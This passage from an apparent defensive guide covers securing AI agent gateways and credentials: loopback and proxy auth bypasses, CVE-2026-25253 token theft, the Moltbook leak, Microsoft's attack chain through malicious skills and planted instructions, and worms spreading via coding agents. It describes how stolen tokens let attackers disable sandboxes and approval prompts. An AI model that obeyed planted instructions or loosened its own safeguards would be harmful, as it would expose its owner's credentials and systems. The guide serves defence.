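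A subtler fault is to trust any connection from the same machine. VentureBeat described an OpenClaw gateway that accepted such connections without a credential, which is reasonable only if nobody but the owner can make them. A reverse proxy breaks that assumption. This is a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to another program, often to add encryption or a domain name. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, a stranger's request takes this route:

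1. The stranger connects to the proxy at its public address.
2. The proxy opens a second connection to the gateway over loopback.
3. The gateway checks where this second connection came from, finds 127.0.0.1, and lets the request in without a token.

The owner would see nothing wrong in the gateway's listening address, because it really is listening only on loopback.

Proxies usually attach a line of information, called a header, to each request to record the original sender's address. OpenClaw now treats a loopback connection with such a header as remote. If the gateway uses a token or password, it also rejects requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has listed that proxy. But a client can write headers too. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) describes a flaw, published in March, that could let a forged header make the gateway accept a loopback address as the sender's.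 The proxy therefore has to overwrite the headers it receives instead of adding to them.

An agent's loopback endpoint needs a login even on a computer that only one person uses, because other local programs can connect to it. One of these is the owner's browser, which runs code from every page the owner visits. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Oasis Security that a malicious page could hijack a locally run OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, without a browser add-on. A script in a malicious skill can also connect over loopback.

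### CVE-2026-25253: one click to lose the gateway token

*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the security company depthfirst, describes a flaw of this kind. OpenClaw's control page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the page didn't check this address before connecting to it and sending the stored gateway token. If the link contained the address of an attacker's server, the attacker received the token.

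A single click on the link or a visit to a malicious site was enough to give the attacker the token. The attacker could then connect to the real gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool settings, and run code on the machine, as a later section explains. Listening only on loopback gave no protection, because the victim's browser ran on the same machine and made the outgoing connection itself.

The flaw affects all versions before 2026.1.29. According to SonicWall, that version added a confirmation prompt for any change of gateway address, so an attack now works only if the user approves the new address. Updating doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so anyone who used an older version should replace their token. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists a published demonstration of the attack but no active exploitation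 as of 3 February.

### Reachable, unauthenticated and exploited

Reports of "exposed" agents often confuse reachable, unauthenticated and exploited endpoints. An endpoint is reachable if it responds to a scanner, unauthenticated if it also carries out a stranger's requests without requiring a credential, and exploited only if somebody has abused it.

The security-ratings company SecurityScorecard produced the best-known counts of OpenClaw gateways in February 2026. The figures appeared in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a count from Censys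 data for the end of March.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What is known about access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control pages | A researcher obtained credentials and ran skills | MITRE |
| 31 January | 21,639 instances, up from about 1,000 within a week | Most still asked for a token | Censys |
| February | 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses | Reachable | Infosecurity Magazine |
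| February | 42,900 addresses in 82 countries | Reachable; 15,200 instances rated vulnerable to remote code execution | HEAL Security |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 instances | Reachable | Constantinescu |
| 31 March | 63,070 instances | Answered a scan that day | CyberDesserts |

The number of reachable gateways rose very fast and then fell, but the table can't show how many of them a stranger could have accessed. Censys found that most required a token, and SecurityScorecard's main figures don't separate gateways with a login from those without.

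The share of vulnerable gateways is also uncertain. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent, which matches 15,200 out of 42,900, but Infosecurity Magazine gives 63 percent. If SecurityScorecard judged by version numbers, as scanners commonly do, either figure could include gateways whose only known flaw, like CVE-2026-25253, can't be exploited without a click from the owner.

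The evidence of exploitation is even weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't prove anyone broke in through OpenClaw, because the same machine or network address may have had other problems before.

Attackers use automated searches to find exposed endpoints, so a little-known address is no protection. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, logged 52 requests related to AI agents and services on a decoy server between 10 March and 13 April 2026. It also found systematic searches for MCP servers and AI assistants' settings files on a small web host that had neither.

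### Counts of exposed MCP servers

SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (December 2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found about 1,000 MCP servers on the internet with no authorization. Censys found 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The two companies searched in different ways, so the gap between their counts doesn't measure growth. Censys had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase between its own counts may come from finding services that were already online.

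Censys could read the servers' tool lists without logging in, but it never called a tool. Some servers may be unfinished, or may ask for a credential when a client tries to call a tool. One server looked like a company's production server, with API keys in its resources, but was probably a decoy.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 live servers and found that 3,233 of them, or 40.55 percent, offered their tools without authentication. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer-management system, meant for internal use, which gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often servers expose sensitive data.

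In the one scan that measured openness directly, 106 of 464 servers, about 23 percent, required no credential to use their tools. Some of those may be open on purpose, such as a server that only gives weather forecasts. Padilla's study found that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers tested had no OAuth, but that figure isn't the share that were open, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token.

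Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. Censys counted the same number of system-control services, based only on tool names, so Padilla's figure may not be an independent measurement.

Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla infers that developers deploy servers quickly and without a security review, though some of the missing servers may have moved or been briefly offline. Either way, a clean scan doesn't cover servers that are started after it.

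### Moltbook: when another service leaks the agents' keys

Closing every port doesn't protect a credential that somebody else stores. Moltbook, the forum for agents, kept each agent's account token in a database hosted by Supabase. 404 Media reported at the end of January 2026 that a misconfiguration let anyone take control of those accounts. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the problem. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media independently confirmed that the keys were accessible.

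The security company Wiz found the same fault separately. Its *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website sent a database key to every visitor's browser. This is normal with Supabase, where the public key only identifies the project and a set of rules controls which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave every visitor access to the whole database.

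The Moltbook database held 1.5 million agent tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Only about 17,000 people had registered the agents. The tokens gave access to Moltbook accounts, but not to the owners' computers or accounts with model providers. Exposing the private messages may have done more harm, because some contained OpenAI keys in plain text.

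Outsiders could also edit posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in a popular post and reached many agents at once.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, less than two hours later, protected the tokens and email addresses but left the posts open to changes. Wiz kept testing and found more open tables, and Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00 the next day. Anyone who runs a similar database can do the same test by requesting a private table with the public key while logged out. The request should return nothing.

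Moltbook reset the agents' tokens, but only the owners could revoke the OpenAI keys in the agents' messages. Agents should never send a key in a message, even if the channel seems private. Each outside service should have a credential that works nowhere else.

### Closing the endpoints and checking each step

Before changing anything, the owner should record in the credential inventory where the gateway runs, how people log in and who can message its agents. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends relaxing only one restriction at a time and testing after each change.

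1. List every program that accepts connections, on every machine where agents or their tools run. The operating system can show each program's address and port. Include MCP servers, model servers and databases. To check the list, match each entry to a program that somebody needs, stop the others, and look again after a restart.
2. Set the remaining programs to listen on loopback. For a container, the usual method is to let the program listen inside it and have the host publish the port on the host's own loopback address. List the ports again, then try to connect from another device on the same network. The attempt should fail.
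3. Require a login even on loopback, with a long random token. OpenClaw's audit tool warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. Try to connect with no token, with a wrong one and with the right one; only the last should work. On an MCP server, test a harmless tool call as well as the tool list, since a server may protect one and not the other.
4. Use a private tunnel for remote access. An SSH tunnel carries an encrypted connection to the machine and delivers it to loopback. A private network such as Tailscale can do this for a set of approved devices. The connection should work through the tunnel and fail without it. Tailscale's Serve feature shares a program within the private network, but its Funnel feature publishes it to the internet.
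5. Test from outside, using a phone on mobile data or a server elsewhere. Scan all ports on every public address, including IPv6 addresses, and try each domain name too. Censys found that 38.5 percent of MCP services answered only when the request included a hostname, so a scan of bare addresses would have missed them. Only the ports that the owner meant to open should answer.

Testing from outside the machine can reveal faults that aren't visible in its own settings. Docker, a common program for running containers, sends traffic for published ports along a route that ordinary firewall rules may not cover, so a port can be open even when the firewall appears to block it. IPv6 also needs its own firewall rules.

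OpenClaw can accept a Tailscale identity in place of the gateway token. Its documentation advises against this where untrusted code may run on the machine, which includes any machine with unvetted extensions.

Some organisations need a reverse proxy so that staff can use their normal company login. OpenClaw advises them to make the proxy the only path to the gateway, list only its exact address as trusted, and have the proxy overwrite any identity headers a client sends. Two tests cover most of this. A connection that bypasses the proxy should fail, and a request with someone else's identity in its headers should not be accepted as coming from that person.

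The agent can still take instructions through its chat accounts after its ports are closed. The owner should approve each sender individually, then check that the agent ignores a message from an unapproved account. Every approved sender can use the agent's tools and any credentials those tools can reach, so an agent on a shared channel should have few tools and no personal credentials.

### Replacing what was reachable

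If a gateway accepted requests without a login, or ran a version with a flaw that let outsiders in, the owner should assume that somebody read everything it could expose. That includes the gateway token, any credentials in its settings, environment, transcripts or memory files, and any stored in accounts that the agent's tools could open, such as a mailbox. If the gateway was reachable but required a strong token and had no known flaw, replacing that token is a reasonable minimum.

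The owner can use logs to add credentials to this list but shouldn't rely on them to remove any, because an intruder who controlled the agent may have altered the logs. The owner should also look for unfamiliar senders and loosened tool settings, since either could let the intruder back in.

The owner has to close the endpoint before adding new credentials, or a thief can read those too. A later section covers the order of revocation. To confirm each replacement, the owner should try the old credential and check that the issuing service rejects it. If the gateway password comes from an environment variable, the owner also has to restart the gateway, because the old password works until then.

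## Why credential theft and malicious code are treated as one problem

An intruder with stolen credentials can sometimes use them to run code, which can then steal more credentials. Someone who breaks into a gateway can usually do more than read its keys, so the owner also has to check afterwards for tool settings the intruder may have loosened. Microsoft's Defender researchers built their February 2026 advice about OpenClaw around this overlap, writing that companies should treat the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keep it off ordinary workstations.

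### Microsoft's argument

The researchers describe one supply chain that delivers untrusted code through skills and other extensions, and another that delivers untrusted instructions through emails, web pages and posts. The code and the instructions both end up in the loop from the bug-fix example, where hostile text can make the agent run code and hostile code can write the text that the model reads next. The agent is logged in to its owner's accounts throughout, so anything that takes over the loop has working credentials.

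An overnight script also holds credentials, but its author chose its commands in advance, whereas an agent chooses commands as it works, partly based on text written by strangers. An agent can also carry changes from one run to the next in memory files, schedules and permissions, so a single bad input can still affect it after the input is gone.

Microsoft illustrates the argument with a five-step attack:

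1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub and promotes it, or waits for people to find it by searching.
2. A developer installs the skill because it seems to suit a task. If the settings allow it, the agent may install the skill without asking anyone.
3. The skill gets at the agent's tokens, cached logins, settings and transcripts. It may also change the files that guide later runs, such as task lists and schedules.
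4. The attacker uses the tokens to make ordinary requests to the owner's email, code or cloud services. In the logs, these requests look much like the agent's own work.
5. The attacker makes a lasting change, for example by granting an outside app access to an account, scheduling a task or leaving a tool permanently approved.

By the end of step 3, the attacker may no longer need the malicious code. Deleting the skill at that point would not revoke the copied tokens, and after step 5 it would not remove the outside app's access either. Replacing the tokens while the skill is still installed does not help either, because the skill can read the new ones. An attacker can also skip the first two steps by planting instructions in a feed that agents check regularly, such as Moltbook.

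Microsoft presents this as a plausible attack and names no attacker who completed all five steps. It also sells the products it recommends for most of the protective measures. But researchers have seen the steps happen separately. The ClawHub campaigns described earlier roughly match the first three, and the skill that tried to make agents reinstall it is an example of the fifth.

### How a stolen credential leads to running code

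Under ambient authority, malicious code can easily steal credentials, because a program can read whatever its account can read. An attacker with a stolen credential can run malicious code only if that credential grants permission to change what some machine runs.

An attacker who steals OpenClaw's gateway token can use it to run commands on the owner's machine. In the attack that depthfirst described, a single click on a link sends the token to the attacker, who logs in to the gateway as its operator. An operator can edit the settings, so the attacker turns off the prompts that ask for approval before a command runs, moves command execution out of the sandbox and onto the machine itself, and asks the gateway to run a command. The attacker needs no further software flaw after logging in, because the owner could have made all the same requests. An owner who relies on the sandbox and the approval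 prompts to contain malicious code therefore also relies on the token staying secret.

A stolen login can also make a software flaw more dangerous. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) cites CVE-2026-24763, a flaw in how OpenClaw ran Docker containers that let an authenticated user inject commands. The login requirement doesn't stop a thief who has a working token.

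Many credentials can't be turned into running code at all:

| Stolen credential | What a thief can do with it | Can it lead to running code? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Change settings and use all the agent's tools | Yes, on the gateway's machine |
| SSH key or cloud administrator key | Log in to servers or create new ones | Yes, on those servers |
| Token with write access to a repository | Change source code or the automated build | Yes, once a developer or build server runs the changed code |
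| Publishing token | Release new versions of a package | Yes, on machines that install them |
| Mailbox or chat login | Read reset links and old messages, or send the agent orders | Sometimes, through another credential or through the agent |
| Model provider key | Run up charges | Usually not |
| Read-only key for a weather service | Read forecasts | No |

Owners can add the last column to their credential inventory to see which thefts call for checking machines and code as well as issuing a new key.

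### Following one token through a package worm

Publishing tokens are a special case because a thief can use one to publish code that automatically steals more of them. A program that spreads this way is a worm. The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025, and a second wave followed in November. The infected machines in GitGuardian's study came from the second wave.

*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) lists three more outbreaks in 2026: Mini Shai-Hulud, ChainDrop and Tensorlake. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that an already documented Shai-Hulud payload came back in September 2026 after a gap of 111 days, and that the security company Aikido found it in four npm releases.

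The ChainDrop worm, from August 2026, shows the cycle most clearly. The steps below follow an imaginary developer who maintains a small npm package. They are based on the account in *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on research by the security company StepSecurity.

1. The attackers take over the automated release process of keyv, a storage library with 154 million downloads a week, and use it to publish a malicious version.
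2. The developer installs a tool that depends on keyv and gets the new version with it. npm runs a script from the package during installation, and the script starts the worm.
3. The worm searches the environment variables and more than 140 file locations for tokens to package registries, cloud providers and build services. On GitHub's build machines it also searches the memory of running programs.
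4. It finds the developer's npm token and uses it to publish malicious versions of the packages that the developer works on in that environment.
5. Other people install the developer's package, and the worm searches their machines in turn.

The attackers don't need to do anything more after the first release. A coding agent that installs or updates packages as part of a job can take the developer's place in step 2, and the worm then searches whatever the agent's account can read.

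The first malicious release went out through npm's "trusted publishing" rather than with a token stored in a file. Under trusted publishing, the build service obtains a short-lived credential for each release, so developers don't have to keep a permanent one. This protects against someone who copies a key file, but attackers who control the release process can make it request a valid credential for them.

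Proof of origin has a similar weakness, because a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how a package was built, can be accurate even when the package contains malicious code. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the Tensorlake worm of October 2026 spread with valid attestations.

Estimates of ChainDrop's size differ. StepSecurity counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count by Aikido of about three times as many packages. The companies may have counted at different times or by different rules.

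*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the figure that sounds most alarming, and nearly all of those installs come from three packages (keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache). Together they are downloaded 451.5 million times a week, or just under two billion times a month. File-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so installing one tool can add three downloads to the total. The total also counts the packages' normal downloads, most of which would have been of harmless versions.

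Whether a worm keeps growing depends on how many machines install each malicious release and how many of those machines have a useful token. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 machines install an average release before npm removes it, and one in 500 has a token for a package the worm hasn't reached yet. Each release then leads to about four more, and the worm spreads quickly. If people wait before updating and only 400 machines install the release, each one leads to 0.8 more on average and the worm dies out. The same happens if 2,000 machines install it but only one in 2,500 has such a token. A defence against malicious code and a defence against credential theft can therefore each stop the same worm.

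Recent worms also use coding agents to stay on a machine or to spread. ChainDrop changed the settings of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, so uninstalling the package may not remove it. Tensorlake's worm looked for Claude settings along with cloud credentials. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that steals developers' keys and uses a fake MCP server to spread through AI coding assistants.

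The basic cycle, however, needs only a package manager and a readable token, so it would work on a machine with no agent. The worms are strong evidence that stolen credentials lead to more malicious code and vice versa, but weaker evidence about whether agents make the problem worse.

### What users and developers report

Akhond and colleagues, at York University, looked for evidence from people who run OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, posted between January and July 2026, and 358 security-tagged issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models selected 1,218 posts that might concern security. After checking these and the issues by hand, the researchers kept 162 posts and 180 issues.

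They then labelled each report with entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses, producing 521 labels of 59 types. Access problems, such as missing logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3 percent of the labels, followed by exposure of sensitive data at 18.4 percent, injection at 16.7 percent, unsafe execution at 11.7 percent and poorly protected secrets at 6.7 percent.

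Some reports contain several of these at once. One Reddit post describes an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, plaintext credentials and missing logs. Another has five labels, covering data exposure, weak credential protection, access control, requests to internal services and code injection. A third tells of developers who installed something that quietly took their cloud credentials and SSH keys. Such posts fit Microsoft's picture well, but the totals show that the overlap comes almost entirely from Reddit:

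| Source | Reports | Labels | Labels per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 162 | 329 | 2.03 |
| GitHub | 180 | 192 | 1.07 |

If every GitHub issue has at least one label, no more than 12 of the 180 can have two or more. The difference from Reddit probably arises because a Reddit user often describes a whole installation and everything that seems wrong with it, while a developer normally files one issue per fault. It is therefore hard to tell how far the weaknesses are connected and how far people just mention them together.

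The reports show which problems people encountered or worried about, and that one installation can have several of them. They don't show that each weakness was exploitable. The researchers say that a label doesn't mean this, and they advise against reading the percentages as the real frequency of each weakness. The post with five labels mentions more than 900 exposed gateways, which sounds like a figure from the news rather than something the writer saw at home. The two human annotators agreed exactly on about 95 percent of the posts, so the labelling was consistent, but they would also agree on how to label a post that repeats a rumour.

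More importantly for Microsoft's argument, the labels don't record the order of events. A post labelled with both exposure and unsafe execution could describe malicious code that stole a key, a stolen key that let someone run code, or two separate faults. Akhond and colleagues suggest that exposure often results from failures in access control or injection, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

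### The case for keeping them apart

Treating credential theft and malicious code as one problem can lead an owner to look for malware when there isn't any. Most of the leaky skills in the SkillsMP study were written carelessly, not maliciously. A company that only looked for hostile code would miss most of those leaks, because a malware scanner wouldn't flag a mistake like a forgotten print statement.

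A thief can also use a stolen key without running any code on the victim's systems. Whoever spent $600,000 of METR's model credits only had to send normal requests to the provider. In the Trend Micro demonstration, a support agent leaked a table of tokens through approved tools, without any malicious program. The owner is more likely to notice such thefts from unusual bills or account activity than from a scan of the machine.

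Some malicious code mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer or deletes files instead of stealing credentials, so vetting extensions is worthwhile even for an agent that holds no secrets.

Existing classifications also separate the problems. In their survey of OpenClaw, Wang and colleagues put malicious skills among threats to the execution layer and credential leakage among threats to the interaction layer, where the agent communicates with people and other agents. This makes it easier to check that each layer has a defence. But a malicious skill that reads an SSH key and sends it away belongs in both categories. If a company gives each layer to a different team, neither may investigate the whole theft.

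Microsoft distinguishes the place where code runs, such as an OpenClaw installation, from the place where instructions spread, such as Moltbook, because they behave differently under attack and different teams usually own them. A company's device team, for example, can control what people install but not what strangers post on a forum. This distinction doesn't contradict the rest of Microsoft's argument, because it separates two ways into the agent, and either can end in credential theft.

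### Separate prevention, shared recovery

Each view is right about a different stage of an attack. A measure that prevents one kind of theft often does nothing against another:

| Route | What prevents it | Why that measure doesn't cover the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leak | Keeping secrets out of output and published files | A thief can still read the secrets where they are stored |
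| Injected instructions | Removing the untrusted text, the secrets or the exits from a session | A plugin can send keys away without involving the model |
| Malicious extension | Reviewing each version before installing it | A harmless extension can still print a key, and the agent still reads strangers' text |
| Exposed endpoint | Listening on loopback and requiring a login | The owner brings extensions and web pages in from the inside |

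The damage from a successful attack depends mainly on what the agent's account and credentials can do, however the attacker got in. Narrow permissions and a separate machine therefore help against all four routes. Reddit users seem to have reached the same conclusion. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the comments, and 58 percent concerned least privilege, isolation or monitoring, which apply whatever the route. Only 12 percent concerned trust in skills and plugins, and 10 percent network exposure. Nobody in the study tested whether the advice works.

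Recovery often has to deal with both stolen credentials and malicious code. Any credential that malicious code could read may have been stolen, and any machine, repository or release that a stolen credential could change may have been tampered with. If an owner rebuilds the machine but keeps the old gateway token, a thief who has that token can log in and loosen the settings again.

The Tensorlake worm exploited this link. Cross reports that it installed a monitor on the victim's machine that deleted the home directory if someone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens. The usual response of revoking tokens first and cleaning up afterwards would have destroyed the victim's files. The section on responding to a leak covers what to do instead.

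Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's whole state folder includes its tokens, while a backup of the workspace folder alone does not. This makes the workspace backup safer to restore after a theft. But the workspace also contains the agent's memory and instructions, so a backup made after the break-in could bring back whatever the attacker planted there.

Some incidents are simpler. If a developer accidentally publishes a read-only key for a weather service, replacing it is enough. If a malicious skill ran in a sandbox with no credentials or network access, and didn't escape, the owner can delete the sandbox and has nothing to revoke.

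### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the process. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report.

The attackers first got in that June through a tampered programming tool, which one of Binance's wallet engineers had downloaded. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds that this malware replaced a real development tool with a version that could take commands from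 the attackers.

On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies.

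The theft fits the conversion Microsoft describes, because code gave the attackers access to credentials, and credentials let them run code on a far more valuable system. It doesn't closely match the five-step attack, since it involved no malicious skill and no planted text for an agent to read. The AI tool's role is also less clear than that of the credentials. Constantin's account connects the tool to the takeover of the developers' systems, but doesn't trace the stolen credentials to it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says the company's own AI tools became part of the hack, which exposed risks from fake interviews and workplace AI security failures.

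The infection that led to the theft came from the job interview, so Landymore's title puts too much blame on AI coding. The first engineer downloaded the compromised tool while trying to install an AI coding assistant, but Binance caught that infection.

After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). In June it had responded in much the same way on a smaller scale, dealing with one computer and one set of credentials, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the rest of the team.

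## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

After each break-in, Binance replaced credentials that the attackers could already have copied. An agent's owner can decide in advance whether an intruder will find a permanent key in the agent's environment or only a placeholder that is useless anywhere else.

### Five ways to give an agent access

The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest.

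| Method | What malicious code beside the agent can copy | How long the copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a file or environment variable | The key | Until somebody revokes it or it expires |
| Secret store that the agent can read | The same key, once the code asks the store for it | Until somebody revokes it or it expires |
| Short-lived, narrow token | A working token for part of one service | Minutes or hours |
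| Token bound to one client or service | A token that needs the client's private key, or that only one service accepts | Minutes or hours, if the issuer also keeps it short-lived |
| Credential broker | A placeholder | It never works outside the broker's own route |

A secret store, such as a cloud vault, gives the owner one place to replace keys and see which program fetched them. But, as with encrypted storage, malicious code running under the agent's account can usually get the key too. Some stores are also weaker on certain machines. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's sandboxes for agents normally keep keys in the operating system's keychain, but on a Linux server without one, they fall back to a file protected only by its permissions.

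A separate service can keep the permanent key outside the agent's environment and use it to obtain a short-lived token for each job. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes such a system, in which tokens last from seconds to minutes and the agent presents them directly to the target service. The document is a draft for the internet's standards body, not a standard, and it expired in September. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer temporary tokens for their clouds, and GitHub can issue them for chosen repositories. How tightly a token's access can be restricted depends on the service.

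A short-lived token is usually still a bearer token, so a thief can use a copy until it expires. Binding the token to one client makes a stolen copy harder to use. Hartman proposes a method called DPoP, in which the agent generates a key pair and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent then signs every request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature. A token found in a log is useless without the private key, but malicious code in the agent's environment may be able to copy both.

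A credential broker is a separate service that attaches the real credential to a request after the request leaves the agent's environment. Hartman also uses "broker" for the service that issues temporary tokens. Hartman recommends temporary tokens as the default and a credential broker mainly for services that can't issue or check them. The open-source proxy project agentgateway (2026) prefers the credential broker because a temporary token is "still a reusable secret" inside a system that shouldn't be trusted with one.

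They agree that a broker isolates the credential best, but Hartman objects that every request takes an extra hop, all work stops if the broker fails, and the broker has to understand the format of each service it covers. These drawbacks are minor for someone whose agent uses three or four services, but may not be for a company with thousands of agents.

### Tokens that only one MCP server accepts

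An issuer can also bind a token to the service that should receive it. The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires this for remote tool servers that use its authorization rules. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent program to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

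A server must not pass the agent's token on to another service either. If a project-tracking server needs data from GitHub, it must use a separate token that GitHub issued to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. The second service may also record the wrong caller in its logs.

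The agent program should also request only the permissions it needs at the moment. If a later operation needs more, the server can refuse it and list the missing permissions. The program can then ask the user to grant them.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls the July version "a decisive security-hardening pass". That is fair for remote servers that follow it, but there are large gaps:

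- Authorization is still optional.
- Short token lifetimes are only a recommendation.
- A thief who copies a token can still use it at the server it was issued for.
- Servers that the agent starts on the same machine should take their credentials "from the environment", which is the weakest method in the table above.

Developers also have to implement the rules correctly. In the study of 119 MCP servers with OAuth, described earlier, every server had at least one flaw.

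### A 90-day key and a one-hour token

Suppose the developer who wants issue 212 fixed can change 40 repositories. The developer could give the agent a key that lasts 90 days and has full rights over all 40, or a token that expires after an hour and can only change code and open pull requests in the project's own repository.

| | 90-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a thief has | 2,160 hours | 1 hour |
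| Average time, if the theft happens at a random moment | 1,080 hours | 30 minutes |
| Repositories within reach | 40 | 1 |
| What the thief can change | Code, settings, access rights and releases, or delete everything | Code and pull requests |

A short-lived token helps less against a fast thief than the difference in time suggests, because a program can copy 40 repositories in minutes. In that case, the token's narrow scope matters more than its short life. Expiry helps most when somebody finds the credential late, for instance in a transcript or a public log a week afterwards. By then the token has expired, but the key still works for up to 83 days.

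An attacker who stays inside the agent can use each new token the agent receives. If the agent runs around the clock for 90 days, that adds up to 2,160 one-hour tokens. Binding the tokens to the agent doesn't help, because the attacker's requests come from the agent. The attacker can read everything in the repository, write public comments, and push malicious code to a branch, which again puts any credentials in the test job at risk.

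The other 39 repositories stay safe only if the agent can't choose which repository the token covers. Otherwise, the attacker can use the agent to collect tokens for all 40, one by one. The developer's choice of job should therefore set the token's scope before the agent reads any outside text. Hartman's design follows the same principle. The agent must state a reason for each request, but the service that approves requests ignores the reason because an attacker could have written it.

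Replacing the agent's environment after each job can end the attacker's stay, provided the new one doesn't load an infected memory file or skill.

### How a broker handles one request

With a broker, the attacker doesn't get even the one-hour token. Gondolin, a tool that runs an agent's code in a small virtual machine, documents each step in detail. If the agent from the bug-fix example ran in Gondolin, it would fetch issue 212 like this:

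1. Before the agent starts, Gondolin's program on the host machine creates a random placeholder. It puts this in the environment variable where the agent expects its GitHub token. The real token stays on the host.
2. The agent asks GitHub for the issue, with the placeholder in the request header.
3. The request leaves the virtual machine through the host program. The virtual machine trusts a certificate that the host program created, so the host program can decrypt the request.
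4. The host program checks whether this token may go to this destination, and blocks the request if not. The owner can also add rules about the operation, for example to allow reading issues but not changing the repository's settings.
5. The host program replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
6. GitHub's answer comes back through the host program to the agent. If GitHub redirects the request, the host program checks the new address before following it.

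If the agent prints the placeholder, commits it or sends it to a stranger, nobody can use it, because only the host program connects it to the real token.

Gondolin's *Secrets Handling* explains that the tool by default replaces placeholders with real secrets only in request headers, not in the body or URL path. Owners can turn on replacement in the URL query string, but that raises the risk of a service repeating the secret in its response. Any logging code the owner adds may run after the replacement, so it shouldn't record headers or URLs.

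### Brokers from Docker, GitHub and Anthropic

Docker's sandboxes work similarly. A proxy on the host identifies the service a request is for and overwrites the login header with the real credential, while the agent sees only a fixed placeholder. The proxy can fetch the credential from a password manager when needed.

Kits, the add-on packages that configure a sandbox, can still request that the real token be placed inside it. Docker warns that the real token also ends up there if a third-party agent logs in to a service from within the sandbox. Before using a sandbox, the owner should therefore check its environment variables and login files without the agent's help.

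GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a broker for agents that run in automated jobs, the setting where the Johns Hopkins researchers stole credentials. Normally, every program in such a job can read the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's Agentic Workflows put the agent in its own container and keep the secrets in other containers. One adds the model provider's key to model requests, and another starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials. A firewall limits the agent's other traffic.

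Coding agents also need compilers and many other tools, which would be slow to install again in every container, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the job's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects a secret only if somebody remembered to cover its folder.

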